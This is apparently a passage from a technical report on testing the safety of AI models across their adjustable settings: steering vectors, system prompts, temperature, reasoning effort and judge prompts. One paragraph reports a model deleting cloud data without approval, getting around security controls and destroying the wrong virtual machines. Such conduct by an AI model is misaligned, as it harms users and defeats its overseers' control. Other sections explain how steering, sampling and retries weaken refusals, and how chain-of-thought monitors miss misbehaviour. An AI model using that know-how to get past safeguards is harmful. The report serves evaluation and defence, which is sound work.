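
Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found the same problem with two vectors that a business might well want. One made models less likely to refuse innocent requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read. Both worked as intended, and on Llama-2-7B, for example, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%. But when the researchers sent 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%, and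 the JSON vector raised the share for Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. It is easy to see why a compliance vector might do this, but answering in JSON has no obvious connection with refusing harmful requests.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect partly to the first few tokens of the reply. When models refuse, they usually do so immediately, and a reply that opens with a bracket or "Sure" tends to continue in the same way. Steering changed the token probabilities most in those first few tokens.

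There is also a geometric explanation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations that controls refusal. They obtained it the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses when w·h, the extent of the activations along some direction w, exceeds a threshold. Steering changes that quantity to

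w·h + α(w·v).

If v points partly against w, then w·v is negative, and increasing α moves every harmful request closer to the threshold by the same amount. For example, if w·v = −2 and all the harmful requests start between 2 and 4 above the threshold, the model refuses all of them until α reaches 1, and answers all of them by α = 2. The failure rate therefore stays flat and then rises steeply, even though the shift in activations is linear in α.

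Li and colleagues tested this explanation on six models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests came with simple attempts to get around the model's refusals, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A trait's name did not predict whether its vector would raise or lower the rate; for example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer.

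The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor of how fast the unsafe rate changed with steering strength (α). For one type of attack, the cosine of that angle explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. In Qwen 32B, a difference of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with a difference of about 19 points in the unsafe rate per unit of α.

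That is strong evidence of a connection, but removing the overlap had a much smaller effect than the correlation suggests. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in the unsafe rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

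The best figures for effect sizes at each strength come from *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), which two of the same researchers published in August. They steered three models towards accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They measured unsafe answers in seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with different attacks. The table gives the average change from the unsteered model in percentage points. The unsteered averages were 24.5% for Qwen 7B, 9.0% for Qwen 14B and 1.5% for Llama 8B.

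| α | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −11.5 | −5.7 | +9.0 |
| −1.0 | −7.6 | −5.0 | +3.4 |
| −0.5 | −4.1 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| +0.5 | +5.2 | +8.2 | +2.0 |
| +1.0 | +10.5 | +17.8 | +11.0 |
| +1.5 | +14.2 | +25.6 | +23.9 |

Qwen 7B's curve is close to a straight line, so an evaluator who had tested it at 0.5 could have predicted the result at 1.5 fairly well. The same method would have predicted about 6 points for Llama 8B, a quarter of the true figure. Llama's curve is steeper still on plain requests, where the increases were 0.4, 8.0 and 24.4 points, so tripling the strength multiplied the effect by about sixty. Llama also became less safe whether the vector was applied in the positive or negative direction. In the earlier study, Li and colleagues had summarised each vector by the slope between −1.5 and 1.5, which cannot describe a curve that rises at both ends.

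### Removing the safety cost

If the damage to refusal came from the same part of the vector as the wanted trait, a developer would have to accept one to get the other. Li and Kasneci found that the two are largely separate. They looked for a single direction r, of length 1, to remove from the vector:

v* = v − (r·v) r.

The researchers found r by optimisation rather than taking it from the known refusal direction. They adjusted it step by step to bring the steered model's refusals of harmful requests back to at least the unsteered level. To avoid doing harm elsewhere, they also required the model's output on prompts that call up the trait to stay close to what the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless requests not to increase. When they dropped both constraints in a test on Llama 8B, the model was very safe but refused an additional 50% of harmless requests.

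With the constraints in place, the average changes at α = 1.5 fell from +14.2, +25.6 and +23.9 points to −9.5, −1.1 and +2.7. Both Qwen models were safer than without steering. Averaged over the three traits, the largest remaining increase for any combination of model, strength and attack was 4.6 points. Removing the standard refusal direction had helped far less. At α = 1, Llama still answered about 51% of requests unsafely in the worst case, compared with 8.3% after the new repair and 4.7% without steering.

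At α = ±1, the repaired vectors had about 105% of the original vectors' effect on the trait in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama 8B and 88% in Qwen 14B, where positive steering lost about a quarter of its effect. On Llama, the original vectors had pushed refusals of innocent requests that sound dangerous below the normal level. With the repaired vectors, the refusal rate was about 4 points higher.

Removing one direction eliminated most of the damage. On Qwen 7B, removing two or more preserved less of the trait and improved safety little or not at all. The vectors appear to cause the damage by interfering with something the models use to refuse, but the standard refusal direction is a poor estimate of what they interfere with. A low cosine similarity with that direction is therefore not enough evidence that a vector is safe.

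Li and Kasneci found r at strengths of ±0.5, or ±0.25 for the largest model, where they expected the response to be roughly linear. The repair still worked at ±1.5 and against three kinds of attack that they had not used in the optimisation. These results are encouraging for developers, who can apply the repair without retraining the model. But the main experiments cover only three traits, chosen because they were the easiest to steer, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The repair also protects only refusals, because the optimisation measures nothing else, so nothing in it prevents the shifts in flattery or political opinion that Siu and colleagues observed.

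### Which strengths to test

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that a developer first find the largest strength at which text is still coherent, then choose the value below it that best expresses the trait without raising cross-entropy too far. This is a sensible way to pick one setting, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the rest of the range is safe. A model can be most dangerous while its text is still fluent, as Cao and colleagues' model was at a strength of 2.5. Limiting changes to ordinary text does not protect the other traits either. Siu and colleagues applied such a limit, and social behaviours and moral and political judgements still shifted by more than 10 points on average in Llama-3.1-8B.

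The example assistant permits strengths from 0 to 1, and its grid tests 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If its vector behaved like Llama's on plain requests, the increase would be 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5 but 8 points at the permitted maximum of 1, which the grid omits. The evaluator should therefore add 0 and 1 to the grid, and keep the interior points in case risk peaks between the ends. Testing seven strengths in nine areas of behaviour, with 1,000 prompts for each combination, produces 63,000 outputs for one vector under one system prompt. Even then, the evaluator can't draw conclusions about an untested strength such as 0.95 without a limit on how fast risk can change between tested values. If a second vector is used at the same time, its strengths would also need to be tested in combination with those of the first.

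A certificate also has to identify the vector, its length, and the layer and tokens at which the model adds it. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. If users can adjust the strength, it may change with every request, so the developer has to run those tests over the whole permitted range before release.

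## System prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort

An evaluator can check whether a model behaves similarly at neighbouring steering strengths, such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but system prompts have no such order. No prompt lies halfway between "Answer briefly" and "Answer like a pirate", and two prompts that differ by one word may produce less similar behaviour than two with no words in common. Even if an evaluator tests nine of the example assistant's ten permitted prompts, the results put no limit on the risk of the tenth.

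Companies' own tests show that the system prompt affects safety. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included the refusal policy, because the model then reasoned explicitly about that policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, with the same model accessed through the API without a system prompt. The safety instructions in the site's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Results from the site therefore do not carry over to a business that uses the API with its own system prompt.

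### Measuring how far a prompt moves a model

One way to put prompts on a scale is to count their instructions. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) started from lists of one-sentence statements that express a trait, such as agreeableness, or its opposite. They put k of these statements in the system prompt, under the line "You abide by the following principles", and called k the steering budget. They showed the model other statements about the same trait and asked whether it would say each one. The yes-or-no answers give the model's profile, a probability distribution for how strongly it shows the trait.

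The steerability index measures how much closer the prompt brings that profile to the extreme:

γ_k = [W(p₀, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻).

Here p₀ is the model's profile without steering, and p_k is its profile with k steering statements. p⁺ is the profile of a model that always answers in the trait's direction, and p⁻ is the profile of one that always answers in the opposite direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work depends on how much probability moves and how far. The index lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the prompt moved the model away from the trait. Steering towards the opposite trait has its own index, with p⁻ as the target.

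Suppose for simplicity that a profile is a single number, the share of agreeable answers. If three statements raise it from 70% to 90%, the distance to the extreme falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the index is 0.2. Because this model starts at 70%, its index could not exceed 0.3 for steering towards agreeableness, but could reach 0.7 for steering towards disagreeableness. If an evaluator uses the failure rate on a safety test instead, the index is R(c) − R(c₀), the change in risk from the default prompt.

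Miehling and colleagues tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. The figures for IBM's Granite 7B were 0.05 and 0.16. The more advanced models moved further and levelled off after fewer statements. Adding statements usually increased the effect, with the most pronounced exceptions in Microsoft's Phi-3 medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a defence against attacks that fill the prompt with examples might also make a model less responsive to long lists of principles.

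The models date from 2024, and the method covers one trait at a time. It is useful for comparing how strongly models respond to prompts of one form, but less useful for predicting the effects of prompts that businesses write. The index averages over randomly chosen statements, so it could miss the effect of one unusual line that makes a prompt harmful. xAI blamed three lines for Grok's posts in July 2025, and an average over other lines would hardly have predicted their combined effect.

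### ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm settings

Some products give users preset style controls. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Counting the default as a third setting for each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which apply on top of the chosen personality, the user's custom instructions and any saved memories. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the options probably work as an extension of the custom instructions, which would make them additions to the prompt.

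OpenAI tells users that they can "keep the same capabilities" while changing the style, but its help page gives no measurements. The closest evidence comes mainly from models trained to change their style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the results. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief.

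The warmth itself appears to be responsible. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and, apart from the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have found almost nothing wrong.

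Ibrahim and colleagues also tried prompting, which is closer to what ChatGPT's users do. They gave three of the original models a system prompt containing the same warmth instructions. Accuracy fell in a similar way, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B, both when users stated wrong beliefs.

The study did not test ChatGPT's own controls, so it does not show whether the warmth setting reduces accuracy. OpenAI's statement could be true of capabilities measured by standard tests even if warmer replies endorse more of users' mistakes. An evaluator could find out by asking the same questions at each warmth setting, with and without the user stating a false belief.

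### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's output. The model first gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, known as a logit. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

or p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T) for short, where T is the temperature. Suppose that a reply to a harmful request can open with "Sorry" (score 2), "Well" (score 1) or "Sure" (score 0):

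| T | Sorry | Well | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. "Sorry" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Sure" at T = 1, and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

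A higher temperature makes this reply more dangerous, but it can make other replies safer. If "Sure" had a score of 2 and "Sorry" a score of 0, the model would always open with "Sure" at T = 0 but would open with "Sorry" 9% of the time at T = 1. Average risk can therefore rise, fall or stay level as the temperature increases, depending on how often the model's most likely opening is a refusal.

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to total 1. With top-k set to 2 and T = 1, "Sure" disappears from the example, "Sorry" rises to 73.1% and "Well" rises to 26.9%.

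Top-p can make risk jump as the temperature changes. With top-p set to 0.95, in software that applies the temperature first, "Sure" drops out at T = 0.5 because "Sorry" and "Well" together have 98.4% of the probability. At T = 1 they have only 91.0%, so "Sure" stays in, at 9.0%. At a temperature of about 0.74, the probability of "Sure" jumps from zero to 5%. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that risk changes smoothly with temperature when a cut-off of this kind is in use, even though the temperature formula is smooth.

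### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how sampling affects refusals, using four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, using five different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices). A language model then labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose five replies at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

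| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Slightly more than half of the average increase occurs between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. Evaluators often test at temperature 0 so that others can reproduce their results, but a product that runs at even a low temperature will behave less consistently than the model did in those tests.

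Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but Llama produced identical text across all five seeds for only 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%, probably because of small rounding differences in the graphics processors. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five replies were identical, so some of the flips at temperature 0 come from the grading.

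Many flips were also between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the share of prompts that changed label at least once across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed from about a quarter to 11.4%. For Llama, requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

Refusals were less stable at a temperature of 1.0, but the share of fully compliant replies was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. Another possible reason is that the model sometimes refused prompts it would have answered under greedy decoding, as in the example with the scores reversed.

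For Llama, a single reply chosen from a prompt's 20 replies disagreed with the majority label for about 7.5% of prompts. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when an evaluation mixes temperatures, which gives at least 97% agreement with the majority. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, three replies give only 96.0% and 94.8% agreement. Five replies give 100%, but only because the majority label comes from those same five replies, so the experiment cannot show how many are enough at high temperatures.

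The majority label is also the wrong target for an evaluator who wants R(c). If a model complies with a prompt on two runs out of ten, the majority label is a refusal, although the prompt causes a failure 20% of the time. One reply per prompt gives an estimate of R(c) that is correct on average. If the evaluator can collect 3,000 replies and has enough prompts, sending 3,000 different prompts once gives a more precise estimate than sending 1,000 prompts three times each, because new prompts also reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

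Repeated replies matter more when users can try again. If each attempt fails safely with probability 1 − q, then at least one of n independent attempts gets a harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If every reply opening with "Sure" goes on to comply, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds in the three-token example is 61% at T = 1 and 15% at T = 0.5. In Larsen's data, 454 pairs of model and prompt had at least one compliant reply among the 20 replies. For the median pair, a user would need two attempts on average.

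All of these replies came from models without a system prompt and with top-p and top-k switched off. The flip rates could be quite different in a product that uses any of the three.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much thinking they do. The usual levels are none, low, medium, high, extra high and max, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). These levels don't specify a fixed amount of thinking, so one company's "medium" may involve much more than another's. Adding all six levels to the example assistant would increase its grid from 1,250 configurations to 7,500.

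Extra thinking can make a model much safer when the danger is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose the model had to work out from scattered information. Across a range of text lengths, the share of safe replies was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. With no extra text around the request, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. An evaluator who tested only short requests would therefore miss most of the difference between medium and high effort.

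Higher reasoning effort does not always improve results, particularly when the model has to act in time. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents in a simulated physical environment that runs in real time. For a model listed as Sol, the collision count was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the highest level tested. Low is Sol's default, so comparing only the default with the highest level would show an improvement and hide the better result at medium. The other seven models default to medium, so an evaluation that leaves every model on its default would compare Sol at low effort with the others at medium.

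Developers have begun to publish results by effort level, though more for ability than for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against effort, but its main table of disallowed content gives each model one score per category. The card does connect effort with one safety problem, seriously unwanted actions during coding work. OpenAI simulated such work based on its staff's use of its models, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol took these actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. They included deleting cloud data without approval and using tricks to get around security controls. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model couldn't find them and deleted work on three others.

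OpenAI suspects that the behaviour arises partly because the model is more persistent at the highest effort levels, which OpenAI staff use widely. It also observed stronger effects with system prompts that emphasised persistence. No measured curve supports the suspected link to effort, and the absolute rates were low. Still, this suggests that tests at medium effort with a neutral prompt could miss the behaviour.

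Reasoning effort also affects how easily an evaluator can detect problems. OpenAI had another model read GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought and judge whether Sol had misbehaved, for instance by promising work it could not do. Detection generally improved as the chains grew longer. At low effort there is less reasoning to read, so a low number of detected problems may partly reflect problems that the monitoring model missed.

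An average score can hide what happens to individual tasks as effort rises. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that a model called Inkling gained 21 questions and lost 5 when moved from low to medium effort, a net gain of 16. It failed all four attempts at each of the five it lost. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. The highest setting is not always the best overall either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max.

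A safety score could likewise improve with effort while some requests become dangerous, so the evaluator should keep the results for each prompt.

### The evaluator's own settings

An evaluation's own settings can change the score even when the model stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the tests. Reasonable choices of settings can also have large effects.

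*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used test packages, with the same 300 questions per test, greedy decoding and no worked examples. The scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages use the same test names but score different things. On TruthfulQA, one compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer, another compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and the third uses its own joint multiple-choice format. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

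Li, Fan and Zhuang used a single package to compare three models under up to 48 combinations of prompt template, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring rule. On each of five benchmarks, the order of at least one pair of models depended on the combination. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse innocent requests, all six rankings of the three models appeared. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win could have found a defensible setting that ranked it first.

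Some of these settings also exist in the finished product, and the evaluator should copy the product's values for them. If the product runs at a temperature of 0.7 with a long system prompt, a test at temperature 0 with a short prompt measures a different configuration. The scoring rule has no counterpart in the product, so the evaluator has to choose it, and the choice can change the score substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

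Open-ended replies are often scored by another language model, which follows a prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once, and the judge graded the same replies under every prompt. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt.

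Half of the prompts told the judge to examine a reply claim by claim, and half asked for an overall verdict. Some also gave the judge an expert identity. These differences had less effect than the choice of words. Among three prompts with the same structure and kind of framing, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points. One of the three wordings was consistently stricter for most models. Some versions of it described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

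The sensitivity depended on the model and the subject. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Across subjects, the rate varied most for copyright, by 39.6 points, and not at all for harassment. Larsen found that refusals were also least stable for copyright, so some of that instability may come from judges who have no clear standard for what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so could not determine which wording was most accurate.

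Differences of this size can decide whether a model passes. With a tolerance of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 wordings. GPT-4.1 is much less sensitive, but with a tolerance of 5% it would pass under eight of the 12. A certificate therefore has to name the judge model and give its exact prompt. When a result is close to the tolerance, the evaluator should also grade the replies again with other wordings. This takes little compute because the model under test does not have to run again.

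## Interactions between dials and combinatorial testing

Most of the experiments so far changed one dial and left the others alone. A deployed assistant uses all its dials at once, and two settings that are harmless separately may fail together. Let R₀₀ be the risk with two dials at their defaults, R₁₀ and R₀₁ the risks after changing only the first or only the second, and R₁₁ the risk after changing both. The interaction between the two changes is

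I = R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀.

Suppose a stronger steering vector and a new system prompt each raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% on their own. If the effects add, the risk with both is 0.5% and I is zero. If the measured risk with both is 60%, I is 59.5 percentage points, a two-way interaction that neither single-dial test revealed. A t-way interaction is an effect that appears only when t dials take particular values together. xAI blamed Grok's posts on three lines of instructions acting together, which would be a three-way interaction if all three were necessary.

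Software engineers have long had this problem with programs that offer many options. One solution is combinatorial testing, which uses a short list of configurations that together contain every small combination of settings at least once.

### Feature models

An evaluator first has to know which configurations are possible. A feature model records this as a tree of options, with rules about which options can go together. *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (Pett, Thüm and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified car with 11 features. The car must have a body and a gearbox, and the gearbox is either manual or automatic. The radio is optional, and only a car with a radio can have navigation, Bluetooth or ports. If it has ports, it needs a USB port, a CD slot or both.

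Eleven yes-or-no choices would allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, but the rules leave only 34 valid cars. For each of the two gearbox choices, there is one valid car without a radio and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 with one, so the total is 2 × 17 = 34.

Feature models can also have constraints between branches of the tree. If one of the example assistant's ten prompts sets up a children's tutor, the developer might forbid temperatures above 0.5 with that prompt. This rules out two temperatures, each with 25 combinations of mixing weight and steering strength, so it removes 50 of the 1,250 configurations and leaves 1,200.

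### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of configurations in which, for any t dials, every combination of their values appears at least once. The example assistant has three dials with five values each and a choice of ten prompts. For t = 2, the list needs at least 50 configurations, because there are 10 × 5 = 50 ways to combine a prompt with a steering strength and each configuration contains only one of them. For t = 3, it needs at least 10 × 5 × 5 = 250.

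Both minimums are achievable. Number the five values of each continuous dial from 0 to 4 and the prompts from 0 to 9. For every prompt p and mixing weight i, choose steering strength number i + p and temperature number i + 2p, in each case keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Prompt 1 then has these five rows:

| Mixing weight | Steering strength | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
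| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The other nine prompts have five rows each, with the columns shifted by different amounts. Every value of every dial appears once with every prompt, and every pair of values from two continuous dials appears twice. If prompt 1 is the children's tutor, the evaluator can lower the two forbidden temperatures to permitted ones without losing any other pair, because every pair in those rows that does not involve the prompt also appears under prompt 6.

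| What the list covers | Configurations needed | Outputs at 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 10 | 10,000 |
| Every pair of values | 50 | 50,000 |
| Every triple of values | 250 | 250,000 |
| The whole grid | 1,250 | 1,250,000 |

The saving grows with the number of dials. A fifth dial with five values would increase the grid to 6,250 configurations, but 50 would still cover every pair. Ten on–off switches have 1,024 configurations, and six are enough to cover every pair.

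If the assistant fails whenever prompt 7 is combined with a steering strength of 0.9, the fault affects 25 configurations on the grid, and the 50-row array is certain to contain one of them. Fifty configurations drawn at random would miss all 25 about 36% of the time. The array can miss a fault that depends on all four dials, such as the single unsafe configuration out of 1,250 in the grid described at the start. If nothing is known about where that configuration lies, a 50-row array has a 4% chance of including it and a 250-row array has a 20% chance.

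A test that includes the bad configuration can still miss the failure. A program that crashes under certain settings usually crashes every time, so one run reveals the fault, while a model in a bad configuration fails only with some probability. The evaluator therefore has to send each configuration enough prompts to observe a failure. With a budget of 50,000 outputs, the evaluator could send 1,000 prompts to each row of the array or 40 prompts to every configuration on the grid. Forty prompts are enough to expose a configuration that fails 60% of the time, so testing the whole grid is better for severe failures. But a configuration with a 2% risk, twice the tolerance, would produce no failures in 40 prompts about 45% of the time. Covering arrays make most sense when switching configurations is expensive, when there are too many configurations to try each one, or when the tolerance is low.

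### How many settings a software fault needs

Combinatorial testing depends on the observation that, in ordinary software, one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. This comes from research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from 1999 to 2004 into how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger known failures, which NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises. A two-factor fault might appear only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. According to Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, nobody had reported a failure that needed more than six variables.

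If no fault depends on more than t factors, testing every t-way combination of settings will trigger every fault. NIST therefore calls coverage of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The example assistant has only four dials, so covering every four-way combination means testing the whole grid, which doesn't reduce the number of tests. The approach becomes useful with perhaps a dozen dials.

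The evidence covers only failures that somebody found, and a failure that needs seven particular settings is much harder to find than one that needs two. High-order faults may therefore be underrepresented in the records, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot fix this. Checking requires testing every configuration of a real system and counting how many faults there are of each order.

### JHipster

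Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, tested every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates the code for web applications. Its users choose a database, a login method, a build tool and other options, and the feature model allows just over 26,000 configurations. Building the test system took eight person-months. The tests ran on 80 machines over four nights and used 4,376 hours of processor time.

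Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (about 36%) failed. Six faults caused 99.1% of these failures. Five were interactions between two settings. For example, every configuration that combined the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool failed because a template left out a required component. The sixth fault occurred only when a monolithic application used MariaDB and Docker without a search engine, a combination of four settings.

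The researchers could then check how many of the six faults a smaller sample would have found.

| Sample size | What the sample covers | Faults found | Average for random samples of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every option | 2 | 2.18 |
| 41 | Every pair | 5 | 4.49 |
| 126 | Every triple | 6 | 5.28 |
| 374 | Every four-way combination | 6 | 5.58 |

A sample of 126 configurations, less than 0.5% of the total, revealed all six faults. This was partly luck, because a sample that covers every combination of three settings is not guaranteed to reveal a fault that depends on four. JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations that they considered representative, and these revealed none of the six.

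Random samples did almost as well, but they are good at finding different faults. The rarest fault, MongoDB combined with social login, affected 128 configurations. A random sample of 41 would include at least one of them about 18% of the time, whereas a sample that covers all pairs must include one. The four-way fault affected 1,468 configurations, and a random sample of 41 would catch it about 90% of the time, but the pairwise sample of 41 missed it. Covering arrays are most useful for finding faults caused by rare combinations of few settings, while random sampling is good at finding common faults, however many settings they involve.

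### More options than a fault seems to need

JHipster is only one program, but *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) used 135 known faults from 24 open-source C systems. For each fault, it checked whether each of ten algorithms had chosen a configuration containing the fault. Every algorithm caught more than 66% of the faults. Almost 84% of the faults depended on one or two options, in line with NIST's data, but some depended on as many as seven, so six is not a firm limit.

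Algorithms that chose more configurations found more faults, but in many situations the most efficient algorithm chose only two, one with every option on and one with every option off. This works because many faults can be found just by switching on the faulty code. It misses faults that appear only when one option is on and another is off, such as one in the image library Libpng. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is testing all the dials at their minimum and then all at their maximum. With steering, this could miss the most dangerous strength, which was in the middle of the range for Cao and colleagues' model.

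The first comparison ignored constraints between options. When Medeiros and colleagues included them on a smaller set of systems, computing the samples took so much longer that they could not use three-way or four-way coverage. The short construction for the example assistant works because the assistant has four dials and one simple rule.

A deeper objection to counting options is that a fault can depend on more settings than it appears to. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (Krieter, Thüm and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with code adapted from BusyBox, a set of Unix tools for small devices. One line prints a variable when the debugging option is on, and another creates that variable only when the block-size option is on. The program therefore fails to compile with debugging on and block size off, but only if the file-transfer option is on and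 either downloading or uploading is enabled, because otherwise the compiler skips the section containing both lines. The fault depends on four settings, although the two lines' own conditions involve only two.

A standard algorithm chose seven configurations that covered every pair of options. One had debugging on and block size off, as pairwise coverage requires, but it also had file transfer off. The compiler therefore never processed the faulty line, and all seven configurations would have passed.

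AI models have similar problems. If top-k is 1, the software always picks the most probable token and the temperature has no effect. A row that combines a risky prompt, a high temperature and a top-k of 1 would count as covering the prompt and the temperature without testing them together. The evaluator can prevent this with a rule in the feature model, because the sampling software is simple enough to understand. For BusyBox, Krieter and colleagues propose a more general remedy: read from the code which options activate each line, then cover combinations of lines instead of options. On 27 real systems, this usually needed fewer configurations as well. Nobody can do the same for a language model's weights, because they contain no list of which settings activate which behaviour.

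Pett and colleagues suggest covering a group of critical options more thoroughly than the rest when an evaluator suspects higher-order faults but cannot test for them across all options. The critical group might be the dials that users control. However, the method is not designed to cover combinations across groups, such as a user's temperature setting with a developer's mixing weight.

### Language-model inference as a configurable system

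*Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, February 2026) applies these methods to the settings that control how a language model generates text. It builds a feature model of Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library for running models. The feature model has 96 features, each a switch or one chosen value of a numerical setting, such as a temperature of 0.7. Its constraints come from the documentation, the source code and trial runs. Even with only a few values per setting, it allows about 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations.

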